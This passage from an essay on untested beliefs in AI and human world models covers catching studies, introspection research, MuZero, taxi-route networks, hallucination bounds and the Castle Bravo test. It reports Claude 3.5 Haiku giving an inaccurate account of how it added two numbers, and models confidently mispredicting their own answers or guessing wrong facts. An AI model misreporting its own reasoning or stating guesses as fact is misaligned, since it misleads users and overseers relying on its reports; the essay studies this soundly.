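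Lu and colleagues suggest dropping the assumption that an agent is competent everywhere and checking one part of its world model at a time. If the agent passes a set of either-or questions about one action in one state, they can bound its error there without assuming anything about the rest of the model. With no failures and *n* = 51, their bound is about 0.01 whatever the true probability is. This is ten times tighter than the original bound when the true probability is one half, but it is still too loose to help with a one-in-a-thousand event.

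The demonstration used a maze with 625 positions and an agent that had seen too little of the maze to model all of it correctly. When a key and a door were in places where the agent had passed the check, it fetched the key and opened the door by a nearly optimal route. When a pen and paper were in places where it had failed, it wandered and often got stuck in loops. Its errors about those places had not hurt its performance on the first task. However, the check requires the true probability or a good estimate of it, so it can confirm an agent's belief only where somebody else already knows the answer.

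Lu and colleagues proved that when an agent does badly at a set of goals, we can always invent a different world in which the same behaviour would have been competent. So we can't tell from its failures alone whether the agent has a false picture of the world or plans badly with an accurate one.

A more basic limitation of the theorems is that they show a competent agent must be accurate, but not that training will make an agent competent. The robot that avoids the alley takes a worse route than it could, so it isn't fully competent and isn't a counterexample. To rule out self-protecting beliefs with the theorems, we would first have to show that the agent does nearly as well as possible, and the robot's delivery times alone wouldn't reveal that a faster route exists.

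The assumption that an agent can get from any state to any other also excludes irreversible events. Either-or questions about repeated attempts make sense for the alley, which the robot can try 25 times, but not for driving off the quay, which it can do only once. An agent's record at repeatable tasks therefore doesn't limit how wrong it can be about irreversible events.

A capable agent can also be wrong about the past. In these worlds, what happens next depends only on the current state and the agent's action, so history matters only through the traces it has left. An agent could be optimal for every goal, at any depth, and believe anything about how many people lived in a village in 1840, unless the true figure affects something it could find today, such as an entry in a parish register.

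## Where feedback does not reach, do people and machines in fact hold false beliefs?

A competent agent could believe anything about a village's population in 1840, but this shows only which errors are possible. To find out whether people and machines actually make them, researchers need to compare what guides someone's behaviour with what that person believes. Catching a ball is a good test case because many people do it well and hardly anyone has to explain how.

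### People who can catch but cannot say how

Suppose someone throws a ball straight at a catcher, who watches it all the way. Let α be the angle of the catcher's gaze above the horizontal. Ignoring air resistance, a ball that leaves the thrower's hand at the catcher's eye level and takes *T* seconds to return to that level has a height above it of ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) after *t* seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball travels forward at speed *u* and will arrive exactly at the catcher's eyes, it still has *u*(*T* − *t*) to go. So

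tan α = ½*gt*(*T* − *t*) / *u*(*T* − *t*) = *gt*/2*u*

The tangent of the gaze angle grows steadily until the catch, so the catcher's gaze keeps rising, but more and more slowly. In a gentle throw from 8 metres at 45 degrees, the gaze is at about 27 degrees when the ball is at its highest, and climbs to 45 degrees as the ball comes down. The gaze rises and then falls if the ball will land short, and rises faster and faster if it will pass overhead.

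A catcher can therefore reach the right place without working out where it is. In films, catchers running forward speed up if their gaze starts to drop and slow down if it starts to climb too fast.

Reed, McLeod and Dienes (2010), in *Implicit knowledge and motor skill*, investigated whether catchers know any of this. They first asked 18 people who considered themselves better than average at ball games how they would know whether to move for a ball thrown from 20 metres away. Only one, a physics graduate student working from first principles, mentioned the angle of gaze, and he was wrong about how catchers use it. Some of the others credited "experience" but couldn't say what it had taught them. The rest said they watched for the highest point of the ball's flight and ran forward if that point was closer to the thrower than to them. They can't be doing this, because catchers set off in the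 right direction before the ball reaches its highest point, and nothing in their view marks the moment when it does.

Perhaps these people knew about the angle but didn't think to mention it. Reed and colleagues explained it to 24 students, using a rising rocket and a descending parachutist as examples. They then asked the students to imagine five throws and describe how their gaze would move. Three judges scored the answers. Average accuracy ranged from 98% for the easiest throw to 28% for a ball caught in front of the eyes, the catch that depends on keeping the gaze rising. Most students thought their gaze would go up and then down. They were about equally confident in all five answers. Seven of them played for their university or region, and skill made no detectable difference to accuracy.

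A third group, of nine students, chose from seven written descriptions of their gaze, first after imagining the throws and then straight after catching real balls. Reed and colleagues had asked them to pay attention to their gaze as they caught, and filmed them to check. Accuracy on the eye-level catch was 44% beforehand and 53% afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. On the catch closest to eye level, the film showed their gaze rising throughout, but only one person picked that description. Six said that their gaze had risen and then stayed level, and two that it had dropped sharply at the last moment. Before catching, the skilled players were the most confident in their answers, averaging 7.7 out of 10 against 5.4 for people who didn't play, but they were no more accurate. Only two of the nine were skilled, so the finding about confidence is weak. The mistake about the eye-level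 catch is better supported, since it appeared in both groups.

Reed and colleagues point out that anyone who ran so that their gaze went up and then down would never catch the ball. Believing that their gaze moves this way does players no harm because the belief doesn't control how they run. Years of practice had improved the players' movements without changing how they described them.

Every eye-level catch contradicts the belief, and people can normally tell whether they are looking up or down, so feedback from prediction should have helped here. But a contrary observation corrects a belief only if the learner compares the two, and the players were attending to the ball. Most of the nine who did attend to their gaze still failed to notice how it had moved. Pretraining, by contrast, compares every prediction with the actual text.

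It is less clear that the players had held the false belief all along. Reed and colleagues suspect that people answered by picturing the flight from the side. From there, the ball rises and then falls, so it seems obvious that the eyes following it must do the same. This reasoning would give the right answer for balls that fall short or fly overhead and the wrong one for balls caught at eye level, which is the pattern they found. Some participants may therefore have formed the belief only when they heard the question, too late for practice to have corrected it. Even so, practice had not given them a better basis for answering.

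Reed and colleagues argue against the possibility that catchers knowingly steer by some other quantity, because any such quantity would have to change so closely with the angle of gaze that someone conscious of it could work out the right answer. They also describe an artificial neural network that McLeod and a colleague evolved to run after balls, given only the changing angle of gaze. After about 50 generations it ran as people do, without any theory of catching.

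### How Claude says it adds

A language model has given a similarly mistaken account of its own arithmetic. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the internal signals of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model, as it added 36 and 59. The model used several routes at once, including one that estimated the rough size of the total and another that found its last digit. Together, an estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 gave the model's answer, 95. When the researchers asked how it had got there, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

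Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations, but separately had to find its own way of doing them internally. If so, the model did not lack correction as the players did, but was corrected in the wrong direction. People write that they carried the 1, so pretraining rewards a model for predicting those words.

This example covers only one explanation of one kind of sum, and the tracing method captures only a fraction of what the model computes. The model's explanations are also sometimes accurate. When it worked out the square root of 0.64 in writing, the steps it wrote down matched the ones the researchers traced. Its explanation about carrying is false of the quick answer, but would be true of a model that wrote out a long addition digit by digit.

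### Do newer models know themselves better?

More recent models have some ability to report what is happening inside them, but they are far from reliable. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) recorded the internal activity that a concept, such as text in capitals, produces in a model, then added that activity while the model was doing something else. The model was told that this might happen and asked whether it noticed anything. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought related to loudness or shouting before it had written anything that could have helped it guess. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best of the models tested, but they detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time, even with the injection at its most effective place and strength.

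Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did not find this in eight smaller models. He altered the models' internal activity on some runs but not others, and asked them whether anything had changed. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, they scored 0.5007. Yet in two of the models, a simple classifier that read the same internal activity could tell altered runs from untouched ones, with 95.8% accuracy in one and 75% in the other. A model specially trained to report such changes got all 100 altered runs and all 100 untouched ones right. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the internal state and the verbal report. The trained model's success also suggests that the other models' reports were inaccurate because training had never scored them.

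In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour and then checked the predictions. In one case they added a short misleading statement to a school mathematics problem whose answer was 623. GPT-5.5 answered 622 in nine attempts out of ten, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in all ten. Yet when shown both versions of the problem, each model said that its answer would be the same. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code would call one of a list of built-in functions, but it did so in only one attempt out of five. Zeng and colleagues picked these cases because they were failures, and on average the models did better than a rule based only on how often a model's behaviour changes. But across 18 models, the more capable ones were not always better at predicting themselves. Some middling models beat several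 of the strongest at predicting whether an edit would change an answer.

Zeng and colleagues found that training improved self-prediction in the three families of open models they tried. Their further tests suggest that the models may have learned how language models tend to behave rather than how to examine their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives a related reason for doubt. A model can explain its own internal states better than another model can, but it already works in the format those states are in, so its advantage needn't come from introspection.

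Models may not always need direct training on self-reports to describe themselves accurately. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes models that learned new preferences and then reported them in a separate conversation. At one stage of training, a model scored 0.92 on acting on its preferences and 0.83 on describing them, although its training had never scored the descriptions. The accurate descriptions appeared much later than the behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of their decisions are informative. When other models tried to predict those decisions, seeing the best explanations corrected about a third of their mistakes. Beyond a modest level of ability, though, bigger models did not reliably explain themselves better.

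Newer models seem to have more self-knowledge than Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer suggests, but greater ability doesn't automatically bring it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how AI models work, reports that targeted training can make self-reports more faithful, but that training a model to describe its internal processing honestly can weaken its general abilities.

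### MuZero away from its usual moves

MuZero, a game-playing program, has no separate description of itself that could be false. It learns a model of each game and plans with it, and it has reached superhuman strength at chess, Go and shogi. In keeping with value equivalence, the model has to predict little more than rewards and the value of positions.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) checked how good such models are. They trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, 30 to land a spacecraft, and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They took positions the agents reached in play and went through every possible sequence of the next eight moves for the cart and the next four for the other two games. For each sequence, they compared the reward the model predicted with the reward the real game would give.

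The less likely an agent was to play a sequence, the worse its model predicted the result. This held in all three games and seemed to become more pronounced with training, possibly because the agents settled into narrower habits and saw less of other ways to play. In the cart and spacecraft games, a model from early in training also made large errors when He and colleagues used it to evaluate the same agent's later, more skilful policy. If an agent's model doesn't predict better results for a better policy, the agent won't find that policy by planning for longer.

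Yet MuZero plays well, partly because of how it searches. It runs many imagined games from the current position, and at each step picks the move with the highest value of

*Q* + *c* × π × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

*Q* is the move's estimated value so far, *N* is the number of imagined games that have passed through this position, *n* is the number of those that tried this move, and *c* is about 1.25. The important term is π, the probability that the agent's trained habits give to the move. After 100 imagined games, an untried move with a π of 1% has a bonus of about 0.13. If there were four possible moves and all were equally probable, the bonus would be about 3.1. The search therefore spends little time on moves that the agent seldom makes, which are the ones its model is wrong about.

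To see how much this matters, He and colleagues removed the influence of habit, so that the search treated all moves alike. They also replaced MuZero's learned estimates of distant positions with random play inside the model, so that the results would depend on the model itself. This search worked with the true rules of the game, but with the learned model it failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout, and did much worse in the cart game than it did with the true rules. So habit hides the model's errors by keeping the search away from them, and it also keeps the agent from making the moves that would correct them.

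### Two readings of a taxi's map

The agents in He and colleagues' study had poor models of what they rarely did. A different problem can look the same from the outside. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained language-model-style networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The directions for each ride listed a starting point, a destination and turns such as "north" or "southwest". The networks never saw a map and had to predict the next turn. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes under varying traffic, and one from rides that wandered at random.

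All three networks looked excellent. Nearly every turn they predicted was possible at that intersection, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of places. But Vafa and colleagues used a game to show that a good record of legal moves can prove little. Suppose players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because hardly any column is ever full.

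They therefore used a harder test. If two routes bring a taxi to the same intersection and its destination is the same, the possible ways onward are the same, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after either route. The network trained on random rides passed in about half of the cases, and the others in a tenth or less. Vafa and colleagues also drew the street map implied by the random-ride network's directions. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. When they added random mistakes to correct directions at the same rate, the resulting map stayed much closer to the real Manhattan, so random mistakes could not explain the network's distorted map.

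The difference showed in practice when the network was forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues replaced some of its turns with other legal ones chosen at random, and the table gives the share of rides that stayed on real streets.

| Network trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
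| Shortest routes, varying traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random rides | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Vafa and colleagues concluded that none of the networks came close to recovering the street map. Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas looked inside the network trained on random rides and found a faithful map.

Each intersection had its own pattern of activity inside the network. For 99.6% of intersections, Beckmann and colleagues could tell from this activity that the taxi was there at least 90% of the time. The patterns also contained the correct set of legal moves for 99.4% of intersections. To check that the network used the patterns, they replaced the pattern for the taxi's true position with the pattern for another intersection one move from the destination. The network then usually chose the move that would be correct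 from that intersection. Streets were harder to verify. For a given intersection and move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew more than any other on 76.6% of streets, and was among the five that grew most on 93.3%.

The network's map was good, and it mostly failed because it lost track of its position. Rides in Vafa and colleagues' tests typically started 32 moves from the destination, compared with about 9 in training. The network had the most trouble on long rides that were still far from their destination, which Beckmann and colleagues define as at least 60 moves in with at least 20 to go. These situations made up 0.1% of those in training and 5.4% of those in the test. In them, the signal for the current intersection became much weaker, and the signal for another intersection could overwhelm it. About 8.5% of the test rides included a move along a street that didn't exist.

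The network has patterns for some 4,500 intersections, but most of the variation among them fits into 244 dimensions, so the patterns overlap and are easy to confuse. This does less damage than it might because similar patterns tend to belong to intersections that allow the same moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by the moves that each one allows. For 91% of intersections, the pattern was more like the average of its own group than that of any other. They call this affordance packing, where an affordance is something that a situation allows one to do. Suppose a taxi can leave two corners only by going north or east. If the network confuses the two corners, any move that is legal at one is also legal at the other. It can then use its record of recent positions to find its place again. The mistakes that led to illegal moves tended to involve less similar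 patterns, for intersections with few legal moves in common.

Grouping of this kind appeared early in training. The network could identify legal moves before it could reliably distinguish individual intersections, since the legal moves were enough to predict the next turn fairly well. But two intersections with the same exits lead to different streets, so a network that confuses them will eventually predict an impossible turn.

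To confirm their diagnosis, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the signal for the true position after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. The network's score on the test with two routes to one intersection also rose, from 0.52 to 0.69, though much was still wrong. These improvements would be hard to explain if the network's map were as muddled as the one Vafa and colleagues had drawn. The case is a practical example of what Lu and colleagues had proved, that we can't tell from an agent's failures alone whether it has a false picture of the world or makes bad use of a true one.

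Vafa and colleagues may still be right about the other two networks. When Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to them, they could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in the network trained on shortest routes and 17.1% in the one trained with varying traffic. Both networks were trained only on sensible journeys. The network that learned the city's layout was trained on random rides, which went down streets that no efficient driver would take.

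### Which of these errors are idle?

The four cases differ in whether correcting the error would change what its holder does.

| Case | What is wrong | Would putting it right change the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|
| Catching | The belief that one's gaze falls with the ball | Apparently not |
| Addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku | The account of carrying the 1 | Probably not, for quick answers |
| MuZero | The predicted results of moves it seldom makes | Yes, for some of them |
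| Taxi network trained on random rides | Where it takes the taxi to be | Yes, unless the two places call for the same move |

The catchers' false beliefs about their gaze come closest to being idle. People who described their gaze wrongly still caught the ball, as did the one person who described it correctly. Reed and colleagues didn't run a direct test, which would be to teach some of the catchers the right answer and see whether they caught any differently. They also studied only catching, and a belief that doesn't affect catching could still affect what someone tells a beginner.

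Claude's account of how it adds seems idle for the same reason. Claude gave the account after the answer, and the pathways that produced the answer did not include carrying. It is less clear whether the account is a belief. The model may have no settled view of how it adds and may only produce the usual explanation when asked. Either way, the account is wrong, and checking its sums would not reveal the error.

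MuZero's errors are mostly about things it hasn't tried, and some of them lead it to choose worse moves. In the cart and spacecraft games, planning with the true rules beat planning with the learned model even when habit guided both searches, so better predictions would have changed the agents' moves. An error that makes a good move look bad is self-protecting, like the delivery robot's belief about the alley. Other errors must be idle. If the pole is falling to the left and the model exaggerates how badly a push to the right would turn out, the agent still pushes left, which is the correct move. Because He and colleagues measured average errors over sequences of moves, their results can't show how many errors were of each sort.

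The taxi network's mistakes about its position generally aren't idle, because they guide its next move. They persist because training hardly ever produced the situations that cause them. Confusing two corners with the same exits is a partial exception. The same moves are legal at both corners, but the best one may differ. Even when the same move is best at both, the error stays idle only until the taxi reaches streets that differ.

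The catchers and Claude had a working skill and a separate, false account of it, whereas MuZero and the taxi network each had one model that worked well in familiar situations and badly in others. This affects what researchers can learn from behaviour. Richens and colleagues' method of inferring a world model from an agent's choices, applied to a catcher, would recover the correct rule about gaze but miss the false belief, because the catcher's choices don't depend on it. Asking the catcher how he or she does it would reveal the false belief but not the rule. This doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder's finding that capable models' stated probabilities predict their decisions, since those models were choosing on the same question they had been asked about, while the catchers were describing a process that doesn't use their beliefs about it.

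Wider experience corrects one of these kinds of error better than the other. Training that covers more of a city or a game tests more of a model's predictions, which is why the network trained on random rides was much better than the others. A player who made another thousand catches would get more practice at running but might still say the same thing about their gaze. Ferrara's trained model became accurate because its trainers had scored the report itself.

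## How much of a capable AI's world model would go untested?

The experiments on catchers, Claude, MuZero and the taxi networks each tested for errors in one small area. Nobody has surveyed a capable AI's whole world model to measure how much of it neither kind of feedback has tested. The untested part would include the delivery robot's beliefs about the alley and the porch, and its figure for the Moon if no training text had contradicted it. How large this part seems depends on whether we count individual beliefs, count the questions people ask, or weight beliefs by the decisions that depend on them.

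### Three ways to count

Beliefs can't be counted one by one, because there is no definite number of them. A robot that thinks the Moon is 38,400 km away will also agree, if asked, that it is more than 1 km away, more than 2 km away, and so on. It works these out on demand, and the list can stop anywhere.

Even with a tidier list of beliefs, the untested share depends on what is counted. Suppose an agent has beliefs on ten separate yes-or-no matters and experience has tested nine of them, so 10% of the list is untested. The agent can also combine the ten using "and", "or" and "not". Ten such matters allow 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible situations, and for every set of situations there is a proposition that is true in exactly those. That makes 2¹⁰²⁴ propositions, of which only 2⁵¹² depend on the nine tested matters alone. All the others depend partly or wholly on the untested one, so by this count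 the untested share is almost 100%. If we instead count only the propositions that remain open once the nine are settled, the share is exactly half.

Counting questions gives a definite figure for how much of an AI's world model is untested, but only for a chosen set of questions. A genealogist who asks about villages in 1840 would get a different figure from a programmer who doesn't. Asking a question also changes what is being measured, because a belief that determines the AI's answer is no longer idle, though it remains untested if nobody checks the answer.

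The third method uses Levinstein's weights, which give a belief more weight when choices are likely to depend on it and the stakes are high. If we base the weights on the choices an agent actually faces, idle beliefs get zero weight by definition, so any untested weight comes from beliefs like the ones about the alley and the porch.

### A floor for isolated facts

The best available estimate covers only beliefs about facts that a learner cannot work out from anything else. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls these arbitrary facts and contrasts them with systematic facts, such as 572 being less than 120,523, which follow from rules. One of its examples of an arbitrary fact is a report that a certain person ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives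 another, the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, which no rule dictates.

The argument uses a method devised by Alan Turing and published in 1953 by I. J. Good, who also proved the theorem about free information. Suppose a model's training text states people's birthdays a billion times, covering 200 million people once each and another 40 million people 20 times each. We can estimate the chance that the next statement would be about somebody new by setting aside one of the billion at random. Its subject is missing from the rest only if that person appears exactly once. That is true of 200 million of the billion statements, so about one further statement in five would be about somebody new.

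The model could memorise all 240 million birthdays. But if people then ask about each birthday in proportion to how often further text would mention it, a fifth of the questions will be about people whose birthdays were not among those 240 million. The model can't work those birthdays out, and a guess has only a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

The model could still avoid mistakes by declining to answer, but Kalai and Vempala explain why a model fresh from pretraining tends not to. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days to which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes a model towards something similar, because gradient descent would scale some of its probabilities up or down if that lowered its loss. A calibrated model therefore gives statements it has never seen about as much probability as they have in real text. Since it can't pick out the true ones,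 almost all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know". They proved that, with a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the share of training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has, *N* is the number of training examples, and δ is how far the model is from being calibrated. In the birthday example, *s* is 0.2, the figure Kalai and colleagues also use. With *E* = 364 and *N* = 1 billion, the floor for a calibrated model is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0050, or about 19%. With 10,000 examples, the third term alone is 0.9, so the bound is useless. Kalai and colleagues also proved that a calibrated model can get its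 error rate down to about *s*, so the floor could hardly be higher.

The model may have memorised all the birthdays that appear once, so these are not the ones it gets wrong. Their number only indicates how many birthdays the text leaves out. The 20% is a share of statements, but 83% of the 240 million people in the example appear once.

The proof assumes that the training text contains no mistakes, that each fact can be written in only one way, that the answers follow no pattern, and that questions come up as often as they did in training. Mistakes in the text or several ways of writing a fact would probably raise the error rate, while patterns in the answers would lower it. *Innovation* (2026) adds that one general form of the 2023 bound gives no information once the training set is too large compared with the number of plausible statements missing from it.

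Calibration is the assumption that matters most in practice. Later training can teach a model to decline to answer, which makes it less calibrated in this sense but also wrong less often. Kalai and colleagues note that a program with a list of answers and a calculator would never make a mistake if it replied "I don't know" to everything else.

More text may not remove the floor. Kalai and Vempala observe that in many kinds of collection, the fraction of items that appear exactly once stays about the same as the collection grows. The minutes of a public meeting, for instance, may record things that nobody ever repeats. References to academic papers usually appear in several places, so it is not statistically inevitable that models invent them, and the cases where models have done so must have other causes.

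The lower bound applies to false statements, which are not quite the same as false beliefs. A calibrated model with no information about a stranger's birthday would give each date a probability of 1/365, which is reasonable given what it knows. It can be wrong only if it names a date. So the bound measures how much ignorance leads to false statements, and some of that ignorance involves no false belief.

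### How leading models do on obscure facts

Test scores can hide the difference between ignorance and error. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) presents 1,000 short factual questions for models to answer from memory. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page, Google's official score is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that attempts half the questions and gets them all right scores 2 × 0.5 × 1/(0.5 + 1), or 0.67. A model that attempts every question and gets a third wrong also scores 0.67.

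Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual recall in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which makes it possible to separate wrong answers from partial or missing ones. At the start of November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, and a net score of 46. It therefore got about 22% of the questions wrong and gave partial answers or none to the other 10%.

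Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its hallucination rate was 11%, meaning that it gave wrong answers to 11% of the questions it didn't get right. These figures imply that it got about 59% of all questions right and between 4% and 5% wrong, and gave partial answers or none to 37%. Fable answered more questions correctly, but it also gave nearly five times as many wrong answers.

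Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first for right answers and GPT-6.2 Astra second. GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59%, so when it didn't get a question right, it usually gave a wrong answer. These results are still much better than a year earlier, when Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test and the best models were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The company has since removed questions that had become too easy.

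Some of the wrong answers must be guesses. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests encourage guessing, because they give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a mistake. At *t* = 0.9 a mistake loses nine points, so answering raises the model's expected score only if its credence is above 0.9. A wrong answer under that rule would be good evidence of a false belief, just as Ramsey's bets are evidence of what people think. AA-Omniscience deducts only one point for a mistake, so answering raises the expected score at any credence above a half.

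These percentages don't generalize to an entire world model. The questions are harder than those most people ask, so the models make more errors than they usually would. But each question needs a known answer, so no such test can cover facts that nobody recorded, and models are likely to do worse on those.

### Does the untested part shrink as AI improves?

Much of what makes an AI more capable also exposes more of its errors. Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that does well at more kinds of task and over longer plans has less room for error in its world model, except about rare events. Better inference also lets an AI use well-tested beliefs to correct untested ones.

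Easier experiments should also help, mainly with self-protecting beliefs. If the robot that has given up on the alley could send a camera drone to look easily enough, checking would be worth the effort. Idle beliefs would stay unchecked however easy the experiments became.

A model that knows more can also have more false beliefs, even if a smaller share of its beliefs are false. A small model that stores a million isolated facts and has 2% of them wrong would have 20,000 errors, while a large one that stores 100 million and has 1% wrong would have a million. Something similar happened, on a much smaller scale, between two of Anthropic's models. On an earlier version of AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of questions right, up from 65.4% for Claude Fable 5. It also guessed more, and its wrong answers rose from about 22% to about 24%, which cancelled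 out the gain in the net score. Artificial Analysis (2026) had earlier found that accuracy on these questions generally rises with size among open-weight models, so bigger models will probably keep acquiring beliefs about more remote subjects.

A more capable agent also has more options that it never takes. With five possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about 9.8 million (5¹⁰) plans, and the agent can carry out only one. But its expectations about the rest may all follow from a few beliefs that it has tested. For example, a world with 20 states and 5 actions has only 100 combinations of state and action, and an agent that has tried each combination many times can predict the outcome of each of those plans fairly well. MuZero did badly on unusual sequences of moves because its training had neglected some combinations, not because there were so many sequences.

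This reassurance applies only to plans that recombine familiar steps. An AI that designs a new kind of material, or advises a government on a policy that no country has adopted, is considering steps that nobody has taken, and it could form new false beliefs about each one. A more capable AI will therefore probably have more reliable beliefs about familiar steps, but also form beliefs about new ones faster than experience can test them.

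### Subjects likely to stay untested

A model's own workings are one of these subjects, because ordinary training provides neither kind of feedback on them. Researchers can correct the model by scoring its reports about its internal states, as with Ferrara's trained model, but only for states they know how to measure.

Nobody knows how to measure whether an AI system has conscious experiences. Researchers can at least check theories of human consciousness against what people say they see and feel. A model that learned to write from human descriptions of experience might produce similar descriptions whether or not it had any experiences, so its reports are much weaker evidence. Pretraining tests only whether the model can predict what people write about consciousness. A belief about whether a system is conscious needn't be idle, since someone who thinks it can suffer may treat it more gently.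 But if they are wrong, they may never observe anything that shows their mistake, and in that way the belief is like the robot's belief about the leaking porch.

A belief about the remote past can be corrected only through the traces that remain. No trace shows exactly how many brontosauruses lived in the Jurassic, so neither kind of feedback can reveal a mistake about the number. A capable AI might read traces that people can't, but it can't recover information that no longer exists.

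Feedback on beliefs about the far future will come too late to correct them. Nobody can score a forecast about the year 2500 for nearly five centuries. Trainers can test the same forecasting method over shorter periods, but a method that works over months may fail over centuries. Some beliefs about the far future already guide important choices, such as where to bury nuclear waste.

If no one has tried an action, an agent can't learn its effects from experience or from written records. It can only infer them from similar actions. This is usually good enough for a slightly longer bridge made of ordinary steel, but it is much less reliable for new kinds of action. If an action is irreversible, the first test may come too late to be useful.

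### Large, small or unknown

A large part of a capable AI's world model is untested if we count propositions, and under some ways of listing them, nearly all of it is. The untested part accounts for a smaller share of the questions people ask. Two leading models gave wrong answers to roughly 5% and 22% of hard questions about obscure facts, and everyday questions should produce fewer errors because their answers appear so often in text.

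The untested part of the world model probably has little effect on an agent's present decisions if the agent does its work well. All of its errors together, including the self-protecting ones, can account for no more than the gap between its results and the best possible results. If it achieves 95% of what the best possible agent would, its untested beliefs account for at most the missing 5%. This limit is hard to calculate because people seldom know what the best possible results are.

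Nobody can yet quantify how much untested beliefs will affect an agent's future decisions, because that depends on choices the agent has not faced. A belief that affects no decisions today, like the robot's figure for the Moon, could decide the outcome of a later mission.

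## What happens when an idle belief starts to guide action?

An idle belief can start to guide action when its holder gets a new job, as would happen if an engineer put the delivery robot in charge of a lunar probe. It can also happen in the same job, when the holder connects the belief with something it already does. A famous nuclear accident is an example of a changed job, though not in the way people usually tell the story. Experiments on language models have produced many examples of new connections.

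### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test named Castle Bravo. It released as much energy as 15 million tons of TNT, roughly twice what its designers expected. Within hours, radioactive debris was falling on inhabited atolls more than 100 miles away.

The bomb's fuel contained two kinds of lithium, lithium-6 and lithium-7. Neutrons turn lithium-6 into tritium, which fuels fusion. According to the usual explanation, the designers didn't realize that fast neutrons would also make tritium from lithium-7, so the bomb had much more fuel than they had counted on. This would be a clear example of an idle belief becoming active, since an error about lithium-7 could do no harm until somebody built a bomb that contained it.

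But Bates and Chadwick (2024), of Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, call this explanation false in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time, partly because few had a source of fast enough neutrons. One of the first papers on the subject came out on the day of the test. Its estimate of tritium production was about a seventh of the modern figure, though it covered only one of the ways the reaction can happen. By July, Los Alamos had an estimate close to today's. But when Los Alamos simulated the explosion with modern programs, lithium-7 added little to the yield. The Livermore weapons laboratory got similar results with its own programs. Bates and Chadwick suspect other flaws in the original calculations, and think the real reason may never be known. If they are right, a better figure for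 lithium-7 would hardly have changed the predicted yield.

The damage came from a belief, held by many of the people planning the tests, that debris from a very large bomb would stay in the stratosphere until it had spread out and lost most of its radioactivity. The stratosphere is the layer of air that begins about 60,000 feet above the tropics. Kunkle and Ristvet (2013) explain in *Castle Bravo*, an official history, that its air mixes little with the air below. Dust from the Krakatoa eruption of 1883 had stayed there for months.

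The 1952 Ivy Mike test had seemed to confirm this. It yielded 10.4 megatons, and investigators could account for only about 5% of its debris. But debris that fell unseen into the open ocean would also have been missing. Kunkle and Ristvet write that before Bravo, people regarded fallout from the stratosphere as "more of an academic than a safety problem".

The planners did take precautions. They rejected a staff officer's proposal to worry less about the wind. They allowed for 12 hours of significant fallout, although past experience suggested six, and they accounted for smaller particles than before, which doubled the area they kept clear. They also reasoned that any debris that escaped from the stratosphere would fall at about 5,000 feet an hour, so it would take at least 12 hours to come down and by then would be too weak and scattered to be dangerous.

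The planners based all these calculations on a column of debris 15 miles wide that stopped at the bottom of the stratosphere. The real cloud spread to about 100 miles wide above that level, and it contained grains of pulverised coral large enough to fall fast. Dangerous fallout began to reach Rongelap Atoll, 110 miles away, within five hours. To fall 60,000 feet in five hours, a grain has to average 12,000 feet an hour, more than twice the speed the planners had assumed. Their safety margins allowed for errors in particular numbers, but not for a source of fallout they had left out.

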